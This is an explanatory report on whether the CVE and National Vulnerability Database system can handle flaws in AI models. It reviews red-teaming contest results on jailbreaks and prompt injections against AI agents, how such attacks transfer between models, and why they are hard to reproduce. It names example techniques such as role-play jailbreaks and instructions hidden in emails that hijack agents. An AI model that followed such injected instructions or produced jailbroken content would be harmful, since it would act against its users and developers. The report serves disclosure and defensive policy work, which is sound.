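# Can the public vulnerability system absorb the volume of AI model flaws?

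## How software flaws are reported, and how AI model flaws differ

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed security flaw in a computing product its own ID, made up of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-1731. The ID lets suppliers, researchers and IT departments be sure they mean the same flaw. The wider system around these IDs includes the hundreds of organisations that assign them, a US government database that adds severity ratings, response teams that pass reports from finders to suppliers, and commercial scanning tools that use the data to warn customers.

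The public vulnerability system was developed for conventional software. In recent years, people have also found flaws in how trained AI models behave. For example, a chatbot may give out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, or an AI assistant may follow a command hidden in a web page. Security specialists and AI researchers disagree about whether the existing system can absorb these flaws, which turn up often, carry over from one model to another and are hard to reproduce.

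### The life of an ordinary bug

Suppose a researcher is testing a company's file-transfer server and finds that an over-long file name makes the program write past the end of the memory it reserved. A stranger who chooses the name carefully can run commands on the server. The researcher writes a short script, called a proof of concept, that triggers the bug every time, and then has to decide whom to tell.

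By convention, people who find a software flaw tell the affected suppliers privately, give them time to fix it, and only then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure. Under the CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines*, researchers should contact the supplier before requesting a CVE number, although the programme imposes no disclosure policy of its own. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual elements of such a policy: a reasonable attempt to reach the supplier, an expected response time, an embargo while the supplier works on a fix, and a coordinated date for going public. The supplier's security team runs the script, watches the server crash, traces the crash to a few lines of code and writes a patch.

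If the supplier does not answer, or the faulty code is in a component that dozens of suppliers use, the researcher can turn to a CERT, a response team that receives reports and coordinates disclosure among suppliers. Many CERTs are national bodies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports about products from any supplier.

The bug also needs a CVE ID, which only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign. A CNA is an organisation that the CVE programme has authorised to assign IDs and publish the matching records within an agreed scope. A software company's scope is usually its own products. The CNA whose scope fits best has the first chance to assign the ID. If the company that makes the file-transfer server is not a CNA, the request goes to a CNA of last resort, which covers products that no other CNA covers and steps in when the responsible CNA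 declines. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs one of these, prefers the supplier to make the request but accepts it from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached. According to CERT/CC's *What is CVE?*, CERT/CC can assign IDs for most products but generally does so only for flaws that it coordinates itself.

On the agreed day, the company releases the patch and its advisory, and the CNA publishes a CVE Record, the public entry that describes the bug. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw. CNAs normally take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list in which the researcher's bug, an "out-of-bounds write", is number 787. The record should also list the versions that contain the fix.

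A copy then goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST maintains. NIST analysts have traditionally "enriched" each record by adding a severity score, a list of affected products in a form that machines can match, and a weakness type. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as the complexity of the attack and the privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or above are critical. A bug that lets any stranger on the internet take over a server would probably be rated critical. Since April 2026, NIST has enriched only the records that meet its priority criteria, because its staff could not keep up with submissions (NIST, 2026).

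The hospital that runs the file-transfer server most likely learns of the flaw from its vulnerability scanner, without having read any of this. The scanner is a program that compares the software on the hospital's machines with the product lists in the public data. It finds the server, matches its version number and raises an alert. An administrator installs the update, and the next scan finds the fixed version and clears the alert. Accurate matching depends on accurate data. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers produce false alarms that people must sort out by hand.

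Administrators rarely have time to patch everything at once, so they look for signs that a flaw is dangerous in practice. One sign is an entry in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Catalog, a short list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) uses 1,587 KEV entries as of the start of May 2026, when about 330,000 CVEs had an estimate of how likely attackers were to exploit them.

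Most of the funding for these institutions comes from the US government. MITRE launched the CVE Program in 1999 with federal sponsorship, according to MeriTalk, and is still its secretariat. CISA says the programme is under its "leadership and sponsorship". NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the NVD and pays for it from its federal budget. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the US defence department.

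NIST notes that MITRE and the CNAs do not help patch the flaws on the CVE list. The supplier and the customer do that work. Jerry Gamblin, a researcher at the security firm Empirical Security, reminded the July forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. A shared name lets the supplier and the customer agree on what needs repairing.

### Model flaws, AI application flaws and AI-found flaws

Discussions of "AI vulnerabilities" often run together three things that have little in common.

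A model flaw is a behaviour of a trained AI model that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety or security, whether or not it has caused harm. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse questions about making poisons, and a user gets a recipe by asking the model to play a chemist in a novel. The user has found a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. No code has malfunctioned. This definition of a flaw is close to the one *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI systems, and is wider than the CVE Program's idea of a vulnerability, which covers only security. *FLARE-AI* reserves the word "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Using the recipe to poison a neighbour would be an incident.

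An AI application flaw is a weakness in the software that loads, serves or connects a model. For example, a program might open model files from the internet and, because of careless coding, run any commands a stranger has planted in them. The attack would work whatever the model's output, and even if the file contained no model. A programmer can fix the file loader in the same way as the file-transfer server, and the CVE system can handle both flaws alike.

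One attack can exploit both a model flaw and an application flaw. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the instructions make the model act against its user or operator. The model's tendency to follow those instructions is a model flaw. If the surrounding software also lets the model forward the user's whole mailbox without the user's approval, that is an application flaw, which is easier to fix.

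An AI-found flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability discovered with AI tools. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on that company's threat research, gives the example of CVE-2026-1731, a bug in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found the bug, which then went through the public vulnerability system as any other would. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days.

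CVE numbers rose steeply in 2026. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 published records in all of 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 by 5 December. Between April and November 2026, the monthly count tripled from 5,649 to 17,223. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted bug hunting drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Readers who have heard about jailbreaks could mistake this rise for a surge in flaws in AI models.

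That is an expert's estimate, and far fewer flaws can be traced to an AI tool. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic, the AI company with the best-known bug-hunting programme, with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. According to The Next Web, VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in a study of the first half of 2026. These counts are probably too low because they depend on finders saying which tools they used.

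Gamblin compared the records published from January to April with a forecast made in February and found 46% more than expected. He attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations. GitHub, the code-hosting company, was assigning CVE IDs to its old security advisories, which helped raise its output from 785 records in the same months of 2025 to 4,313. VulnCheck had begun assigning IDs to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. AI-discovered flaws then made up less than 1% of the total. But Gamblin expected GitHub's work on old advisories to level off, and his revised forecast for November was 5,593 records. Three times as many arrived, a gap that old advisories are unlikely to explain.

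The timing points to AI as a cause. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI found that by June, 21 large suppliers and open-source projects were publishing more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in their previous record month. It considers easier discovery almost certainly part of the cause and says greater interest in looking for bugs may also contribute. This evidence suggests that AI-found flaws account for most of the growth since the spring, though nobody has measured their share. Both explanations for the growth, backfilled advisories and AI discovery, involve flaws in software rather than jailbreaks.

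Software flaws found by AI still affect the system's capacity for model flaws, because the people who check them would also have to check any model flaws the system accepts. Some participants in the CVE Program's July forum described report volumes ten times higher than before, with many duplicates and false positives, and said that checking reports was the main bottleneck.

### Four assumptions behind the system

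Unlike the researcher's bug, a flaw in an AI model can lack a definite location, a company that owns it, a script that triggers it every time and a patch that removes it.

Flaws in an AI model are hard to count because they can't be traced to particular lines of code. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each vulnerability gets one CVE Record. To decide whether two problems are separate vulnerabilities, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) ask whether a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. For an overflow, they can tell from the code. But if one user gets a poison recipe from a model through a role-play, another by translating the question into Zulu, and a third by adding a string of apparently random characters, these could be three flaws or a single weakness in the model's training to refuse. Refusal comes from billions of numerical weights, with no separate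 section responsible for it, and retraining might stop the role-play and the translation but not the string of characters. When such inputs are common, a registry could receive ten entries or ten thousand, depending on what counts as one flaw. Counting isn't wholly objective in ordinary software either. After the Linux project became a CNA in 2024, it began to number thousands of bug fixes, and Epoch AI points out that the totals jumped because of this reporting practice.

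The right of first refusal depends on some supplier being responsible for the flaw. Responsibility is already less clear when many software products contain the same library, but the CVE Program has a workable rule for this case. Products that share the vulnerable code share one CVE ID, and once the library's maintainers have fixed it, the other suppliers can adopt the fix. A jailbreak, by contrast, can transfer between models that different companies trained separately, with no shared code and no common upstream maintainer. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal. They found that organisations that receive AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so a finder who wants every affected developer to know must write to each one, on forms that require different information.

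Verifying a flaw requires a test that gives the same result twice. Speakers at the July forum asked finders for a proof of concept and just enough detail to reproduce the problem. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same input may succeed once and then fail ten times in a row. The model may also have changed since the finder's test, or it may behave differently on a website than through a programming interface. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Conventional software also has intermittent bugs, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, but an engineer who finds the cause can usually make the bug appear at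 will. There may be no equivalent step for a jailbreak.

A flaw can receive a CVE ID without a patch. The CVE Program's rules require CNAs to assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, and include a label for products that no longer receive fixes. The later stages do depend on a patch. The hospital's scanner stopped reporting the bug because there was a version without it. A model's developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs or outputs, which may cut a jailbreak's success rate from, say, 60% to 2%, but whether that counts as fixed is a matter of opinion. Customers who use a model over the internet have no update to install, and those who downloaded its weights keep the old behaviour until they replace their copy.

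Researchers need to measure how often model flaws occur, transfer and fail to repeat. How much trouble they cause an institution depends on what it is trying to do with a report.

### What a registry has to do with a report

A registry of flaws, whether it lists software bugs, jailbreaks or accidents, has five tasks, and each of them gives a question that one can put to any institution in the field:

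1. Does it accept the report? This depends on its definition of a flaw and on whose products it covers.
2. Can it tell the flaw apart from others? It needs a rule for deciding that a report is new and not another wording of something already on the list.
3. Can anyone verify it? Somebody has to run a test, on a known version, and decide how many successes in how many attempts are enough.
4. Does the report reach everyone affected? For a flaw that transfers, that may mean competitors of the company that first heard of it.
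5. Can it close the case? There has to be some event, such as a patch, a low enough success rate or the withdrawal of a model, after which people may stop worrying about the entry.

Several parties shared this work for the file-transfer bug. The CNA accepted the report and assigned it a unique number, the supplier verified the flaw and wrote the fix, customers learned of it from the public record and their scanners, and the hospital's administrator resolved the flaw on the hospital's machines. An institution can therefore keep up with one task while falling behind on another. For example, the NVD still lists every CVE it receives, including those NIST has no immediate plans to enrich.

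## How many model flaws there are, how far they transfer and how well they repeat

### What counts as one flaw

A registry could count each input that breaks a model, each technique that such inputs share, or each weakness in training that the techniques exploit. The choice can change the total by a factor of hundreds. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a public contest with cash prizes for prompt injections against AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act for their users. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks from the contest, not counting exact duplicates. The contest had 13 models and 41 scenarios, so a registry with one entry for each pairing of model and scenario would have at most 533 entries. The researchers sorted the attacks by technique into 27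 strategies. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios.

The smaller numbers depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the strategies. A language model wrote more than 150,000 strategy descriptions, a clustering program merged them into nearly 1,000 groups, a second model cut these to a short list, and people settled on 27. A registry that used the clustering program's groups would have had nearly 1,000 entries. Attempts combined four strategies on average, so most would belong under several entries. The count of five depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as the same. Some participants submitted one strategy repeatedly, and Dziemian and colleagues kept these repeats because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

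Nobody can yet count the underlying weaknesses. The largest of the five groups has 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. If so, many of the 8,648 successes could come from a single weakness.

Some developers who pay for jailbreaks count techniques rather than individual inputs. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer every biosafety question in a set chosen in advance. This works for a company testing whether a safeguard holds, but a registry with the same rule would leave out inputs that succeed on one dangerous question and fail on the rest.

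### What the contests found

The best evidence on the supply of model flaws comes from Gray Swan's contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and detailed criteria for success. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. An AI judge gave the first verdict on each submission, and human experts could review it on appeal.

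Participants made about 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested. The average success rate was 12.7% when measured per user session instead of per attack. This per-session rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them.

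The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe was smaller and harder. It drew 464 participants, and in nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 main-round scenarios and against Claude in 13.

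Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for later work on a larger scale, a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. A registry that gave each successful input its own number would have received more entries from this one contest than all the CVE Records published in 2026 up to 5 December, though most of the entries would probably have been variations on a few themes.

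The three overall rates are all close to 3%, but the contests differed in their tasks, their mix of models and what they counted as an attempt, so the similar rates don't mean that models have stopped improving. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that in 2024 clever participants could usually break even the best-guarded models within about a day. He said that developers have since made their models substantially more robust and that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to test the leading models.

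The supply of flaws shows little sign of running out, though. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, without levelling off. Part of that rise must have come from people reusing attacks that had just worked.

These rates overstate the danger from any one attempt outside a contest, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom know as much. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the contests covered a few dozen scenarios, so their totals don't measure flaws in other uses of the models.

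### How far a flaw carries over

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are far higher than those in the contest because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern for 2025 and adds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

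*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found, in a separate set of tests, that attacks that work on more robust models transfer more often. Hidden instructions that hijacked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 also hijacked agents running on other models 82.5% of the time on average. For instructions that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the average was 39.1%.

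Weak targets explain some of this transfer, since a model vulnerable to half of all attacks will be vulnerable to about half of any sample. But attacks taken from the strongest model did better even against weak ones, so they seem to exploit something more general. The exact percentages are less reliable because the sample had only 44 attacks, a few skilled people produced much of the data, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next, which would inflate the figures.

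A report about a robust model should therefore go to many developers, while a report about a weak one may concern only other weak models. The contest doesn't share data this way. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. A developer therefore won't learn through the contest about an attack that broke a competitor's closed model and would also work on its own, unless a participant tried it on both.

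### How many reports people file

Companies receive far fewer reports than the contests would suggest. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they report privately. In March 2026 OpenAI opened one for safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A few days after the launch, the technology news site DIGIT found two rewarded reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six, with an average payout of $250, the programme's minimum. OpenAI's older bounty for security vulnerabilities rewarded 409 reports in its first three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

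Google received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards through a live AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The technology news site heise online reports that Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in all of 2025. That is about 5% of the $17.1 million the company paid for flaws of all kinds.

Reports of AI vulnerabilities are growing quickly on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in 2025, and 1,121 customer programmes had AI in scope, according to HackerOne's press release on that year's report. In its next annual report, HackerOne (2026) found that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had grown 222% in two years. These are among the 92,194 valid reports it draws on, which are mostly about ordinary software. The AI category includes both model flaws, such as misinformation,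 and what are normally AI application flaws, such as "improper output handling", which rose 264%.

These figures are low largely because the programmes restrict what they accept. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. According to the essay on bounties, Google does not pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content. When OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks, they accept them only from approved people who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they ask for techniques that work across a range of questions. Thousands of the contest successes would probably earn nothing under these rules.

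Some people who find flaws never report them to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. According to the essay, the likeliest reason for OpenAI's six rewards is that its systems are already mostly robust. That may be true of reliable hijacks of OpenAI's own products, but it cannot explain the whole gap, since participants in the two earlier contests broke every model they were given. A registry open to all model flaws should plan for far more reports than the bounties receive now, though probably far fewer than the contests did, because few people would submit thousands of variants without a prize for each.

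### Why the same input may fail next time

A company that receives one of these reports will try to reproduce the problem, and the model may refuse even if the report is accurate.

The most common reason is randomness in how a model picks its words. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. At zero, the model always takes the most likely one.

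Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. When only the seed varied, it changed for 13% to 24% of the requests at a temperature of 1.0 and for 5% to 12% at a temperature of zero.

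Larsen used plain requests, without jailbreaks. Responses to copyright requests, where it is debatable what the model ought to do, were by far the least stable, while responses to self-harm requests almost never changed. The judge also added noise. Two judging models agreed on 89% of the answers they both labelled, and for one of the four tested models, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero came from the judge alone.

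The remaining variation at temperature zero is surprising, because the model should then always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces it mainly to how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to a 21-digit number and then subtracting that number can give 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

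The laboratory asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The rewritten code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. That slowdown would be tolerable on a server that a developer kept only for checking reports.

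Batching rarely turns a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three very small models' answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer flagged changes on 0.51% of the safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, lowering the rate to about 0.16%. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change.

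In a follow-up on 55 suspect cases, 22 changed again on standard software, and none changed with calculations that did not depend on the batch. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across 15 models, and more of the changes were towards refusal than away from it. The outcome of a jailbreak that only just works is presumably more likely to change than these averages suggest, because the model is close to refusing.

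The hardware a model runs on can also change its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that answers could differ significantly even when the model always chose the most likely token. Models that reason at length before answering were affected most, because a small early difference can grow over a longer text.

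Differences in a model's setup, as well as in its arithmetic, can change whether an attack works. Most products give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, and a jailbreak that works against one may fail against another. The same model can also behave differently from one mode to another. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 30% of the attacks worked on the Chinese model Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering, and 35% when it did not.

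The developer may also have changed something since the finder's test. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different results over time, and it supplies a "fingerprint" with each answer to help them notice changes on its side. A new model version can make a larger difference. The attacks that worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Once a company retires a model that only it runs, no outsider can repeat the test, whereas anyone could still run an old version of the file-transfer server.

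### The arithmetic of reproduction

Suppose an input succeeds with probability *p* on each try, independently of the other tries. A tester who tries it *n* times sees no success with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 3% and the tester tries ten times, that probability is 0.97^10, or about 74%, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the report was false. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 99 tries.

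| Chance of success per try | Chance of no success in 10 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 598 |

The 3% here is an illustration that happens to match the average success rate in the contests. That average mixes many inputs that never work with some that work often, so it doesn't describe a typical input that someone would report. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. Each attack was rerun only once, so this could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the others were flukes.

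Some of the reports a company receives are likely flukes. Someone who tries 200 inputs that each have a 1% chance of working will probably get one or two successes and report them.

The table shows the appeal of OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work at least half the time. Five tries will nearly always expose such an attack, but proving that it meets the threshold takes more tries. If it succeeds in 10 of 20 tries, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. According to the essay on bounties, OpenAI also accepts less reliable exploits if they have a high impact and the researcher shows that they were not a fluke.

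The essay's author still finds 50% far too high, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one good answer. The formula supports this objection when applied to attackers. An attacker who sends an injection that works 3% of the time to 99 people's email assistants has a 95% chance of hijacking at least one. A low success rate is therefore a weak reason to reject a report of an attack that is easy to repeat.

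Accepting such reports would create a lot of work for triage teams, the people who check incoming reports. Running a prompt 99 times takes little effort, but someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. At a minute per answer, that takes a person more than an hour and a half. If the flaw might transfer and the team tests 13 models, reading the 1,287 answers takes about 21 hours. Testing every success in the contest by Dziemian and colleagues 99 times on a single model would take more than 850,000 runs. Security managers surveyed by HackerOne already report that validating one critical finding takes an average of 30 hours.

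Automatic judges save most of this labour but sometimes report false successes. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for successes will report at least one false success about 63% of the time over 99 tries. A person should therefore read every answer that the judge marks as a success, as Kadadekar did. Fixing the temperature at zero doesn't help much either, because the tries are then hardly independent and the tester learns little more from a hundred nearly identical answers than from one.

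The same calculation applies when a developer says it has fixed the flaw. To be 95% confident that an input now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail 299 times in a row. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%.

A finder can spare the triage team much of this work. The most useful thing to add to a report is how many times the finder tried the exact input and how many times it worked. A tester who knows that an input worked 4 times in 120 can plan for about 90 tries, but "it worked once" is little help. The finder should also send the whole conversation, including the model's answers, and a sentence on what counts as success, so that two people reading the same answer reach the same verdict.

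Besides the version and access channel that developers ask for, the report should give the mode, the temperature if the finder could set it, any system prompt the finder wrote, and the date and time. If the finder tried other models, giving the same pair of numbers for each would show whether other developers need to know about the flaw. The finder cannot see the hidden system prompt or the server load, but the developer may be able to recover them from its logs if the report includes the time of the test.

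## The National Vulnerability Database after reports outgrew its staff

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has too few analysts for ordinary software flaws, let alone jailbreaks. It still copies each new CVE Record within about an hour of publication, but work piles up afterwards, when NIST's analysts enrich the record with details such as the list of affected products. Until they add that list, a scanner that relies on NVD data can't flag the flaw in the hospital's file-transfer server.

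### How the backlog began

NIST relies almost entirely on a single contractor for its analysts. In 2021 a larger company bought that contractor, making it ineligible to compete for a contract reserved for small businesses. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement before February 2024. They had no new contract until May 2024, and the new analysts did not finish training until November.

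The NVD lost about half its funding at the same time, when CISA stopped contributing. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, which implies a total budget of around $7.6 million. Congress also cut NIST's overall budget by almost 12%, according to Security Boulevard's *NIST Struggles with NVD Backlog as 93% of Flaws Remain Unanalyzed* (2024). NIST found one-off sums of about $2.3 million for 2024 and $2 million for 2025, which did not make up for the loss.

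OODA Loop's *An Overview of the NIST NVD Backlog Debacle* (2024) reports that the NVD's staff stayed at 21 people while submissions grew. In one month early in 2024, the staff analysed only 199 of 3,370 new vulnerabilities.

In May 2024, NIST told users that it expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, and NIST never processed more than 5,000 in any month up to the end of 2025. In a November update on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST admitted that its estimate had been optimistic and blamed the format of the data it was receiving from other organisations. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

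The inspector general blames poor planning. NIST's lawyers replied that the evaluation left out much of the funding history, and that the contract had lapsed just as AI use was spreading and the number of discovered flaws was rising fast. For 2024 and 2025, the figures support the inspector general's view. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have handled about 5,300 records a month. That is 63,600 a year, enough for the roughly 48,000 records published in 2025 and about 15,000 old ones. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 that year, which was 45% more than in any previous year but about 6,000 fewer than were published.

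NIST's argument about volume is stronger for 2026. By April, new records were arriving at 5,649 a month, according to Epoch AI, so even the full team would have fallen behind.

Analysts spend most of their time on the product list. They write it in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a format that gives every product a standard name that machines can match. NIST keeps the dictionary of these names. If a product isn't in it, the analyst has to create an entry. Outsiders who want to add one must send an email, which an analyst processes by hand. Even large suppliers struggle with the format, so analysts often redo suppliers' lists.

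CISA started a similar enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, but stopped writing product lists that December, partly because they took so long. NIST is now the only government source of these lists.

Such work is hard to speed up without more people. In *VDB Woes*, a series on the difficulties of running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) writes that the two main hurdles are the time analysis takes, which depends on the size of the team, and the fact that the job never ends. Users also keep asking for more data, faster and with fewer mistakes.

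### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told the VulnCon conference that with current methods "this is just something we can't keep up with", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST now gives priority to a flaw that meets at least one of three criteria:

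- It is in CISA's KEV Catalog of exploited flaws.
- It affects software that the US federal government uses.
- It affects "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order, a category that includes operating systems and web browsers.

All other new records still appear in the database, but with the label "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich one of them, and the agency will do so if it has the resources.

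The bug in the hospital's file-transfer server will qualify if federal agencies use the server. If only a few hundred hospitals use it, the bug may wait indefinitely, and the hospital's scanner will need a list of affected products from the supplier or a commercial database. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

The agency also moved every unenriched record from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". More than 27,000 records had been waiting at the end of 2025, so this greatly shortened the queue without supplying the missing data. None were KEV entries, because NIST had always put those first. Even so, the inspector general examined 226 flaws that had joined the KEV Catalog between February 2024 and December 2025, before NIST had analysed them, and found that 34% took longer than one weekday to enrich.

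NIST used to add its own severity score to every record, but it no longer routinely does so when the organisation that submitted the record has provided one. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program were including scores, and CISA was supplying many of the missing ones. The inspector general estimated that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST also used to reanalyse every modified record, but now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment.

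The changes probably make good use of a small team, but they end a service that many people relied on. The inspector general surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter about the backlog in 2024. Of those who replied, 75% said they relied on the NVD less than before, yet 80% agreed that it offers enrichment data they can't get elsewhere. The signatories were probably more critical of the NVD than the average user.

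### The count for 2026

MITRE took from 1999 until April 2018 to publish the first 100,000 CVE IDs, according to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018). In 2026 the CVE Program published that many in less than eleven months. VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, Cornelißen reports. CVE.ICU, a site that tracks CVE statistics, counted 97,664 for the year as of the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

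To see how far this exceeds NIST's capacity, suppose its analysts had kept up their 2025 pace of about 115 records a day and enriched only new records.

| Period | New records | Records enriched at the 2025 pace | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
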